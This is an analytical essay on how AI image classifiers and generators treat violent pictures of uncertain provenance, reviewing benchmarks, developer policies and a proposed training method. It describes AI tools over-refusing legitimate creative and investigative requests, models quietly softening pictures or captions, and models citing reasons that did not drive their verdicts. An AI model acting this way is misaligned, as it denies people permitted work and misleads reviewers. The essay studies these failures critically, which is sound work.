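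Classifier performance varied more between content categories than between real and generated images. Average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm, and below 0.5 in the more detailed results. Hateful images are hard to classify because their meaning depends on history as well as appearance. Q16 and GPT-4V both classified 58 of them as safe, including tattooed swastikas and a well-known antisemitic caricature.

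None of these scores measures whether a classifier can tell real violence from invented violence. UnsafeBench labels each image as safe or unsafe, gives unsafe images a category, and records each image's source. "Real-world" means only that the image came from LAION-5B, and a web collection of that size inevitably contains film stills, staged stock photographs and paintings. A classifier could therefore classify every UnsafeBench image correctly and still treat A, B and C the same way.

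### Letting the classifier read the rules

In UnsafeBench, GPT-4V had an overall F1 of 0.61 when asked only whether images were safe or unsafe, and 0.71 when the prompt included definitions and an instruction to ignore its own idea of safety. A *policy-conditioned classifier* develops this approach. It is usually a vision-language model that takes a written policy along with the image, so a platform can change a rule by editing the text instead of training a new classifier. The policy could include a sentence such as "violence in feature films is allowed".

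*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of this kind, which can return a category alone or a category with an explanation. On the paper's two test sets, it classified 92.0% and 91.3% of images correctly, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was also about 16 times faster than GPT-4o, taking roughly a third of a second per image.

The first of those results probably overstates how well SafeVision performs. To build that test set, the researchers used four vision-language models to check whether each picture belonged in its category, and kept only the pictures that all four marked as belonging. This removed the ambiguous pictures, and one of the four was the model they built SafeVision from. On UnsafeBench, which other people had labelled, SafeVision scored 71.4%, barely ahead of GPT-4o's 70.3%.

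The second test set contains 2,213 generated images and 650 real-world ones, labelled by hand. One of its 15 categories, adult cartoons, again separates images by appearance. No category depends on whether an event happened, and the classifier receives no captions. A platform could add an exception for films to SafeVision's policy, but we can't tell from these scores whether SafeVision would apply it correctly.

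### An exception for fiction

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a test that does include such an exception. The benchmark, SafeEditBench, has about 60 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is unsafe by ordinary standards, and the other is a copy edited by AI to remove the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labelled the same pictures under five policies. None are unsafe under the most permissive policy, and 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even pictures of people kissing.

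The second most permissive policy bans gratuitous gore, especially from real violence, but allows news reporting and clearly fictional scenes from horror films and video games. This is close to the distinction between A and B, and models did very poorly under it, with F1 scores from 0 to 23 out of 100.

The scores may be low mainly because few of the pictures were unsafe under this policy, rather than because the models can't apply an exception for fiction. If a share p of the pictures is unsafe, a model that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). GLM-4V-9B flagged every picture under the most permissive policy. If it flagged nearly everything under this one too, its score of 14.7 implies that only about 8% of the pictures were unsafe. The same calculation for the strictest policy gives 58%, very close to the published figure. When few pictures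 are unsafe, a handful of false alarms can sharply lower a model's precision, even if they have nothing to do with fiction.

The benchmark also gives the model no caption, so the model can recognise an exception only if the picture itself reveals it. In one test picture, the setting does reveal it: a revolver appears in what looks like a museum display, and the policy allows weapons in historical exhibits. A classifier called QwenGuard labelled the picture unsafe, while the model that Piao and colleagues had trained recognised the setting and allowed it. But a frame from a realistic war film has no similar sign that it is fiction. The annotators would also have had to guess, and a model that guessed differently would lose points without having misapplied the policy.

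SafeEditBench tests fine discrimination by changing part of a picture and keeping nearly everything else in it the same. A test of whether a classifier can tell C from D must instead keep the whole picture the same and change the information the classifier is given about it.

### Knowing when there isn't enough information

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that breaks down the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 simple rules. It also records 92 relations between rules, such as an exception that overrides a ban. Its 2,166 cases each combine an image and a text, and concern nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury.

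In 1,248 of the cases, the image and text don't contain enough information to decide, so the researchers specified the audience (general or children) and the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). A picture of an injury might be acceptable in medical teaching but not in a post for children.

The table below compares ten models with trained human experts. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last row, which gives a percentage of cases.

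| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Say which rules a case involves | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Say how rules affect each other, including exceptions | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide a case once the context is known | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide the same case correctly under every context | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The last two rows show why a test needs to vary the context. A model that ignores the audience and purpose can still get many individual decisions right, because one answer often suits several contexts, but it fails when it has to be right in every context.

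The third row matters most for pictures of violence. Someone who sees a realistic picture of a bombed ward with no reliable caption usually can't tell whether it shows a real attack, so the right answer is often that more information is needed. Guessing would score about 50 on this task, and the best model did only moderately better. Giving the models the relevant rules in a structured form raised their scores by at most 5.5 points. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

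Lu and colleagues didn't vary whether the event was real, but their method would suit that question well. A tester could keep the picture of the ward, add either "this is a frame from a feature film" or "the hospital has confirmed the deaths", and check whether the model's decision changes as the policy requires.

### Bluesky's policy in practice

The Bluesky study comes closest of these tests to a moderator's actual work. Majumdar and colleagues gave models real posts, with text and images, and a policy of about 3,000 words made up of label definitions, community guidelines and detailed rules. Meta's equivalent runs to more than 26,000 words. Their benchmark has 4,000 posts, split equally among random posts, posts Bluesky had already labelled, unlabelled posts that resemble labelled ones, and posts from trusted organisations.

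On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the system Bluesky was using. Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones. Gemini found 67%, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Annotators had judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so these figures depend on fewer than 30 unsafe posts. Gemini's advantage is more convincing among the posts that had not received a label, where annotators judged 35% unsafe and Gemini's F1 was 0.83.

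Specialised safety models did surprisingly badly. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect fixed categories of unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised that to 0.24, but the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.44. Extra safety training can apparently make a classifier worse at following rules it wasn't trained on, including any rule about fiction.

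This test accounts for whether violence is fictional, but inconsistently. The annotators counted fictional violence as safe, and the community guidelines exempt violence in "clearly fictional or artistic contexts" from a ban on graphic content meant to shock or intimidate. But the researchers based the detailed rules for automated labels on Hive's definitions, so the rule for graphic media covers corpses played by actors. A model that labels a bloody image from a film as graphic media follows that rule but contradicts the annotators. Bluesky could reasonably allow the image with a warning, but a single rating of safe or unsafe can't capture that. The overall scores don't show how the models classified film violence.

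The policy also has a separate label for sexual cartoons and art, but none for drawn violence. The annotators and models could read a post's text but not its replies or linked pages, so they couldn't check whether the event in a picture had happened. None of the nine main labels covers deceptive images. A model would get full credit for labeling D graphic, whether or not it detected that the attack was invented.

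### What would better labels record?

A label of safe or unsafe mixes facts about a picture with somebody's policy on it. That is why Piao and colleagues needed five sets of labels for the same pictures. If annotators recorded the facts separately, a platform could change its policy without relabelling anything, and a tester could see which fact a classifier had got wrong. The labels would need to cover at least the following:

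| What to record | Possible values | Can an annotator tell from the image alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Type and severity of violence | Usually |
| Appearance | Photorealistic or not | Usually |
| Origin | Camera, AI model, a mixture, unknown | Often not |
| Event | Happened as presented, happened elsewhere, reconstructed, invented, unknown | Rarely |
| Presentation | As fact, as fiction, unclear | Rarely, because it usually depends on the post |
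| Real people | Identifiable, not identifiable, unknown | Only by recognising them |
| Basis for the labels | Image, caption, credential, investigation | Not applicable |

Annotators can judge the first two from the image, as they already do for Hive. They can also tell that an event is invented when the picture shows a dragon or a famous actor. Otherwise they would have to guess about the event. If they tend to call dark, shaky pictures real, a classifier will learn to treat darkness and shakiness as signs of real violence, and a forger can easily add both. Annotators therefore need the option to answer "unknown", though in a dataset labelled from images alone, that would be the answer for most realistic pictures.

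It would be better to start with pictures whose origin is already known. News agencies know where their photographs came from, studios know which film a still belongs to, and fact-checkers have published verdicts on many false pictures of wars. But film stills tend to have careful lighting and a wide frame, and generated images may contain traces of the generator. A classifier could use these features as another shortcut and appear to identify real events, then fail on a film shot to look like phone footage or a generated reconstruction of a real attack (F).

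Using the same picture with different captions would expose that shortcut, because the pixels alone would not predict the right answer. Some labels would also need to apply to the post rather than the file, because a new caption can change the label from C to D.

Some of the captions would have to be false. Otherwise a classifier could do well by relying on the captions alone, and anyone could get a recording of a real killing past it by calling it a film scene. For pictures with false captions, the test should supply other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the picture or a fact-checker's finding, and accept "unknown" as the right answer when there is none. Labelling enough pictures this way to train a classifier would be expensive, since each one needs a known history, but a few hundred would be enough for a first test of whether an event being real affects existing classifiers' results.

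## How can a model be trained to take provenance into account?

If a classifier fails such a test by giving a post the same verdict whatever its caption, its developers could try to train it to take the caption into account. A model that makes pictures lacks different facts from one that judges other people's pictures, so the two need to learn different things.

### Making a picture and judging one

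The company that runs an image generator knows its pictures are synthetic without needing a detector, but it doesn't know how users will present them. A novelist, a lawyer working from survivors' statements and a propagandist could all type the same request for a bombed hospital ward, and the picture could become C, F or D. The generator, or the checks around it, therefore has to check whether each requested picture would wrong a real person and whether somebody could pass it off as a record of a real event.

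A platform's classifier, or a chatbot asked what an uploaded picture shows, judges or describes someone else's picture. It can usually read the caption, but it has to estimate where the picture came from and whether the event happened. Refusing to judge or describe a shocking picture makes little sense here, because the user already has it.

OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model shouldn't generate extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. But it should agree to limited requests to classify, translate or summarise material the user supplies, including material it wouldn't be allowed to generate, as long as it adds nothing disallowed. OpenAI reasons that an analysis adds very little risk when the user already has the material, and that content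 moderation is a legitimate use.

This reasoning covers harmful content but not a chatbot's harmful mistakes. Grok, for example, wrongly told people that a photograph of a bombed school was years old, which did harm that the photograph itself didn't do.

### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's rule on gore doesn't depend on whether the violence is real. Its exceptions include art, such as a war novel, and news. The rule is in the *Model Spec* and outranks user instructions, so a user can't switch it off but can describe a context, truthfully or not, that fits an exception. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which should help if a user asks why a genuine photograph was "staged". The notes also describe the *Model Spec* as a statement of intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of what the models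 do.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are more explicit. Gemini shouldn't produce shocking or gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", though Google also considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. A separate rule covers factual inaccuracies that could cause serious harm, including inaccurate news about ongoing violence. The two rules deal with different harms, so a bloodless picture of an invented air strike could break only the accuracy rule, and a very gory illustration for a novel could break only the violence rule.

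OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using a real person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which an obvious cartoon of a politician wouldn't do. The policies also ban non-consensual intimate content whether or not it could be mistaken for real, so a user can't excuse a sexual deepfake by labelling it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* depends more on the user's intent. It forbids impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure, or claiming that a human alone made generated content, if the aim is to deceive. A documentary maker who openly recreates a dead president's face would probably be safe under Google's rule, but might need consent under OpenAI's if viewers could mistake the scene for archive footage.

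The rules are less clear about realistic pictures of news events. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, and treats such images as violations of OpenAI's policies. But the usage policies have no separate rule about invented news pictures, and the nearest rule is a general ban on deceit. That ban wouldn't stop lawyers from openly reconstructing a detention camp from testimony, though an automatic check would have to distinguish their request from a forger's.

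OpenAI checks both the request and the picture. One model reviews the request before generation starts, and another reviews all the text and images that go into the generator and then the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test of the standard version, the check on the finished picture caught 598 of 685 pictures that broke the rules, and the check on the request caught another 60. The picture check may have missed some of those 60 through ordinary error, but words can also contain information that the pixels don't. For example, a picture of smoking rubble looks the same whether the user asked for a film poster or for "this morning's strike on Haifa".

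### Choosing an action without knowing the truth

A judging model will often be unsure whether an event happened. It can still choose sensibly if it has an estimate of how likely the event is to be real and its developers have decided how bad each possible mistake would be. Call the probability that the event was real *p*. For each possible action, calculate

expected loss = p × (loss if real) + (1 − p) × (loss if invented)

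and choose the action with the lowest result. This is ordinary decision theory. The numbers below are only illustrative, for a moderator deciding whether to put a realistic picture of a bombed ward behind a warning.

| Action | Loss if real | Loss if invented | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | 1 | 1 + p |
| No warning | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 5.5p |

Some people who should know about an attack won't click through a warning to see a real picture of it. Leaving the warning off does more harm, because the picture may distress viewers and the families of the dead. If the event is invented, a warning is mostly a nuisance.

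The warning has the lower expected loss when 1 + p is less than 0.5 + 5.5p, or when p, the probability that the picture is real, is greater than 1/9 (about 11%). The threshold is low because leaving out a needed warning adds 4 to the loss, while giving an unneeded one adds only 0.5. A moderator who thinks the picture is probably a film still, but has a 20% chance of being real, should therefore use a warning.

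We can use the same numbers to work out when an investigation is worthwhile. If p is 1/2, a moderator who always learned the truth before acting would have an average loss of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for one who just used the warning, so investigating reduces the average loss by at most 0.25. The possible reduction is largest when p is at the threshold, about 0.44, and is only 0.05 when p is 0.9, because the moderator would almost certainly still use the warning after investigating.

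The people who write the policy have to choose these losses, because a model can't learn them from pictures, and reasonable people will choose differently. If they decide that the loss from putting a warning on real evidence is 4 instead of 2, because the warning keeps too many people from seeing the evidence, the threshold rises to 1/5. The losses also depend on how the picture is presented. If someone posts an invented ward as news, viewers may be as upset as they would be by a real one, so the loss from leaving off the warning might be 3 instead of 0.5. The warning would then be better at every value of p. Viewers still wouldn't learn from it that the attack was invented, so labelling the picture as false is a separate decision with its own losses.

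If a sexual video that may be a deepfake shows an identifiable woman who hasn't consented, the probability p that it is a recording doesn't affect the decision. Suppose that leaving the video up does 10 units of harm if it is a recording and 8 if it is generated, and that removing it does 1 unit in either case. Removal is then better for any value of p. Lu and colleagues call a moderation case *decidable* if the known facts lead to a single outcome under the policy, and *underdetermined* if a missing fact could change the outcome. This case is decidable even though nobody knows where the video came from, because a deepfake wrongs the woman too. A model should focus on whether she is identifiable and whether she agreed. Whether the video is a recording may matter to the police, but the video can be removed without waiting for them.

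### A training method, step by step

To use the rule, a model must make good estimates and apply a written policy to them. No published system seems to have had all the training described here. Piao and colleagues have tested the two central stages with a model called SafeGuard-VL, which takes a policy and a picture as input but no caption. The rest is a proposal for extending their method to provenance.

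**1. Annotators label the facts separately, before applying a policy.** They record origin, event, presentation and appearance, and whether a real person is identifiable. Lu and colleagues' labelling method would be useful for this. Their experts mark a condition as met only if the case contains evidence for it, not because it seems likely. To save time, two AI models first judge each case twice. Experts review every case where the four answers differ, and they checked a random 300 of the unanimous cases. That check would matter even more for provenance, since AI models often miss the same fakes.

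**2. Build pairs that differ in one respect.** Each picture appears several times with different captions, metadata or other evidence. Suppose the policy requires a warning on graphic pictures of real deaths, lets fiction through, and requires a label on invented events that someone presents as news. The training examples could then look like this:

| Picture | Caption | Other evidence | Right verdict |
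|---|---|---|---|
| Generated ward | "Illustration from my novel" | The publisher's site shows it in the book | No action |
| The same | "Bombed this morning" | Investigators have established that there was no attack | False-event label |
| Press photograph | "Bombed this morning" | The agency confirms it | Warning |
| The same | "Still from my film" | The agency published it earlier as news | Warning |
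| The same | "Still from my film" | None | Event unknown; warning while someone checks |

The first two rows teach the model that presentation can change a verdict, and the third and fourth teach it that a false caption shouldn't. The developers should then repeat the examples with a different policy, such as one that requires a warning on all realistic gore. Under that policy, every picture in the table needs a warning, whatever its caption. Without such examples, a model could learn to react to the word "novel" even under policies that make it irrelevant.

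As in one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the model should get credit only when it gets every version of a picture right.

**3. Teaching the model to describe what it sees.** In supervised training, a model learns to imitate answers that its developers supply. Piao and colleagues started with descriptions rather than verdicts. They collected about 100,000 pictures containing unsafe material and had their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, write captions for them. The captions tended to leave out the disturbing details, so a more permissive model, Gemma, added those details and changed as little else as possible. Qwen2.5-VL then trained on the corrected captions.

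After this training, the model's score on UnsafeBench, the collection of web and generated pictures, rose from 41.7 to 67.0. When the researchers trained it without the corrected captions, it reached only 53.2, which suggests that a model judges violence better once it can describe it plainly.

To teach a model about provenance, the captions would also have to separate what is visible from what someone would have to find out. "People lying on a hospital floor, with what looks like blood" accurately describes all six ward pictures. A captioner who wrote "Victims of an air strike" for all six would be right about some of them but would only be assuming what the others show.

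**4. Training can reward correct use of a written policy.** In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Piao and colleagues gave the model a picture and a policy, and rewarded it when its verdict matched the human label for that policy. They used *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. If six of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.75. Right answers are 0.25 above the average and become more likely, while wrong ones are 0.75 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that example.

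This second stage raised the UnsafeBench score again, to 72.2. But UnsafeBench uses one policy, and a model that takes provenance into account has to follow whichever policy it receives. On the researchers' own test with five policies, a version with only the reinforcement stage scored 45.6, below the untrained model's 48.7. Training on pairs of original and edited pictures brought it to 49.4. This is weak evidence for using pairs, since the test has only about 120 pictures. The comparison doesn't include the version that went through both stages.

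Another of their experiments shows how each kind of training can fail. They trained models only on the most permissive policy, under which every picture is safe. After supervised training, the model called everything safe and scored zero under the other four policies. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well under those four as it had before training, which Piao and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning reduces overfitting. However, it still called half the pictures unsafe under the policy it had trained on, so it had kept its general ability partly by learning very little. A developer who wants a model to change its verdict when the policy changes should train it on several conflicting policies at once.

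It may be better to start with the prompt than with training. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to the prompt made models more accurate and roughly halved the share of random Bluesky posts they flagged. For the best model, examples of earlier decisions worked about as well as a written policy, though they made the open models more than six times slower. A platform could therefore put a few pairs like those in the table into a prompt and see whether the model's verdicts improve before paying to train it.

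**5. Check the probabilities.** A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Of the pictures it gives a 70% chance of showing a real event, about 70% should show one. Suppose it gives 200 pictures a 5% chance, and 40 of them (20%) turn out to show real events. Under the rule, a 5% chance means no warning, but at the true rate of 20% the average loss per picture is 1.6 without a warning and 1.2 with one.

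Developers can train a model to give calibrated probabilities by penalising it by (p − y)², where p is the probability it gives that the event was real, and y is 1 if the event was real and 0 if it was invented. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerated confidence therefore increases the average penalty.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 30% of the test pictures show real events, a model that gives every picture a 30% chance of being real is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the real ones from the rest. A model can also be right on average but greatly underestimate the chance that dark, shaky phone footage is real. Developers should therefore check the results separately for press photographs, phone videos and films, and again whenever a new generator comes out.

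### When the model believes the user

Some people will lie to a model that treats fiction more mildly. Suppose that half the videos of realistic killings in a moderation queue are real and half are film scenes. At first, 80% of the people who post film scenes mention the film, and only 4% of those who post real killings falsely claim that the footage comes from a film. When a video comes with such a claim, the chance that it is real is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%. That is below the illustrative rule's threshold of 1/9, so the video gets through without a warning. Once people learn this, perhaps 40% of those with real footage start making the claim. The chance that the video is real is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80), or one in three, so it needs a warning.

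A model trained on the earlier posts would keep trusting the claim after it had stopped being reliable. The false captions in the training pairs help only if they resemble the lies people tell, so developers need to keep collecting new examples. They can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a matching scene in a released film.

Trusting a claim of fiction is less risky when the model is generating the picture. If a user says the ward is for a novel, the picture will be invented whether or not the novel exists. The danger is that somebody will later post it as news. OpenAI makes that somewhat harder by putting signed metadata and an invisible watermark in its pictures. It seems reasonable for the model to accept the user's word when the hospital is imaginary and be more careful when the request names a real hospital, a real war and today's date.

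### When the model calls real footage fake

A model that is too suspicious of images may do more damage than one that is too trusting, because calling a genuine recording of a massacre fake helps the killers deny it. Even strong models can be too suspicious, as Claude Fable 5 was with real portraits.

Unlike a detector with a fixed threshold, a chatbot that describes a picture can say that it can't tell whether the picture is real. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the penalty is 1 for this answer, 0 for a correct verdict, and 20 for wrongly calling a real atrocity fake. The model should then call the picture fake only if p, the probability that it is real, is below 1/20. Someone who asks about the Minab graves would be better served by "I can't tell from the picture, but here is what reporters have confirmed" than by a confident guess in either direction.

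Training could accidentally make a model more likely to mistake photographs of real atrocities for generated images. Developers may be reluctant, for good reasons, to collect such photographs and may use generated pictures of violence instead. If most training images of mutilated bodies are generated, the model may learn to treat mutilation itself as a sign of AI. Nobody seems to have tested this. Developers could check how often the model labels verified war photographs as generated. Human rights archives might let them run this test without releasing copies of the photographs.

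### When the model refuses the wrong people

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied the published moderation policies of 14 AI tools and Reddit discussions about six of them. Users described many malicious requests that the tools blocked. They also complained of unjustified blocks on creative work and of getting little help in understanding or appealing decisions. Reddit posts can't show how often these problems occur, because few people post when they get the image they wanted.

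The developers' own tests don't show whether the rules' exceptions work. OpenAI reports that one of its two Images 2.5 models let a rule-breaking picture through in 0.64% of the violence and gore tests, and the other in 1.93%. But every request in the evaluation was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so a system that refused every request would have scored zero. To test the exceptions, a developer would also need to send requests from war novelists, history teachers and investigators, and report how many the system wrongly refuses.

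A model can also make a milder picture instead of refusing or fully complying. OpenAI trained the version of Images 2.0 that reasons before drawing to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, and it produced rule-breaking pictures in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% for the standard version. A less bloody ward may be fine for a novelist, but it could be worse than a refusal for the lawyers with the survivors' statements, because a picture that quietly leaves out the injuries a witness described misrepresents her testimony. The model should at least tell the user what it changed.

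A judging model can also soften its output, as in the captions that Piao and colleagues had to correct. A human rights researcher who asks a model to sort thousands of videos needs to know that a man's hands were tied when he was shot, but a caption that mentions only "a man on the ground" omits the most important fact.

### When the reasons aren't the real ones

A platform that removes a witness's video should tell her why, and a moderator who reviews the decision needs to know what to check. Models readily give reasons, but a plausible reason may have played no part in the verdict. Kim and colleagues found that models mentioned over-smooth skin mainly after calling a portrait AI-generated, which suggests that this happens when they judge provenance.

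Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their decisions. About half of the 177 rules never came up in the answers of gemma4, one of the open models, though many of those rules may not have applied. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. If one labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second more often cited the exceptions to it. These citations can help a human reviewer see where to look, but they don't show whether a model followed the rule or found it afterwards to fit the answer.

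The paired examples allow a better test of a model's stated reasons. If the stated reason for allowing a picture is that the caption identified a film, a tester can remove that caption and change nothing else. If the verdict stays the same, the caption wasn't needed for it. The model might still have had a second good reason, such as recognising the actor, so the tester may need to remove both clues. The tester can also change something missing from the model's explanation, such as the poster's name or the language of the caption. If switching the caption from English to Farsi changes the verdict from "news" to "gratuitous gore", the stated reason was incomplete at best.

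SafeGuard-VL's training doesn't address this problem, because the reward depends only on the verdict. A model that guesses correctly and then invents a justification gets the same reward as one that applied the policy. Developers could give part of the reward for getting the separate facts right, and withhold it when a verdict doesn't follow from the facts the model reported. That would make the reasons more consistent with the verdicts, but only tests like the ones above could show that the reasons influenced the verdicts.

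### Why not ignore provenance?

A developer could avoid most of this work by training the model to judge every realistic picture by its content alone. False captions wouldn't affect its judgments, and it would never label a witness's real video as fake. It would also be much easier to test. For warnings, this approach might lose very little. If 90% of the realistic gore in a news feed is real, then under the illustrative losses, always using a warning gives an average loss only 0.05 per picture higher than perfect knowledge would. The effort of checking each picture would almost certainly outweigh that difference.

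On a site for horror films, where perhaps 2% of the gore is real, the same rule would do worse. Always warning would give an average loss of 1.02 per picture, compared with 0.61 for never warning. But the site could fix this by choosing a different rule for all its pictures, still without a model having to work out where any one of them came from.

The argument is much weaker when the decision is about removal or about what to tell people. A model that ignores provenance has to treat footage from an Iranian morgue the same as an equally gory film scene. Removing both destroys evidence, while keeping both for their possible value as evidence makes an exception for a film that has no such value. The model also can't label the invented ward that someone posted as news, or tell a frightened user whether an attack really happened. Developers could reasonably let a model decide on warnings from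 appearance alone, and train it to use provenance only for decisions like these.
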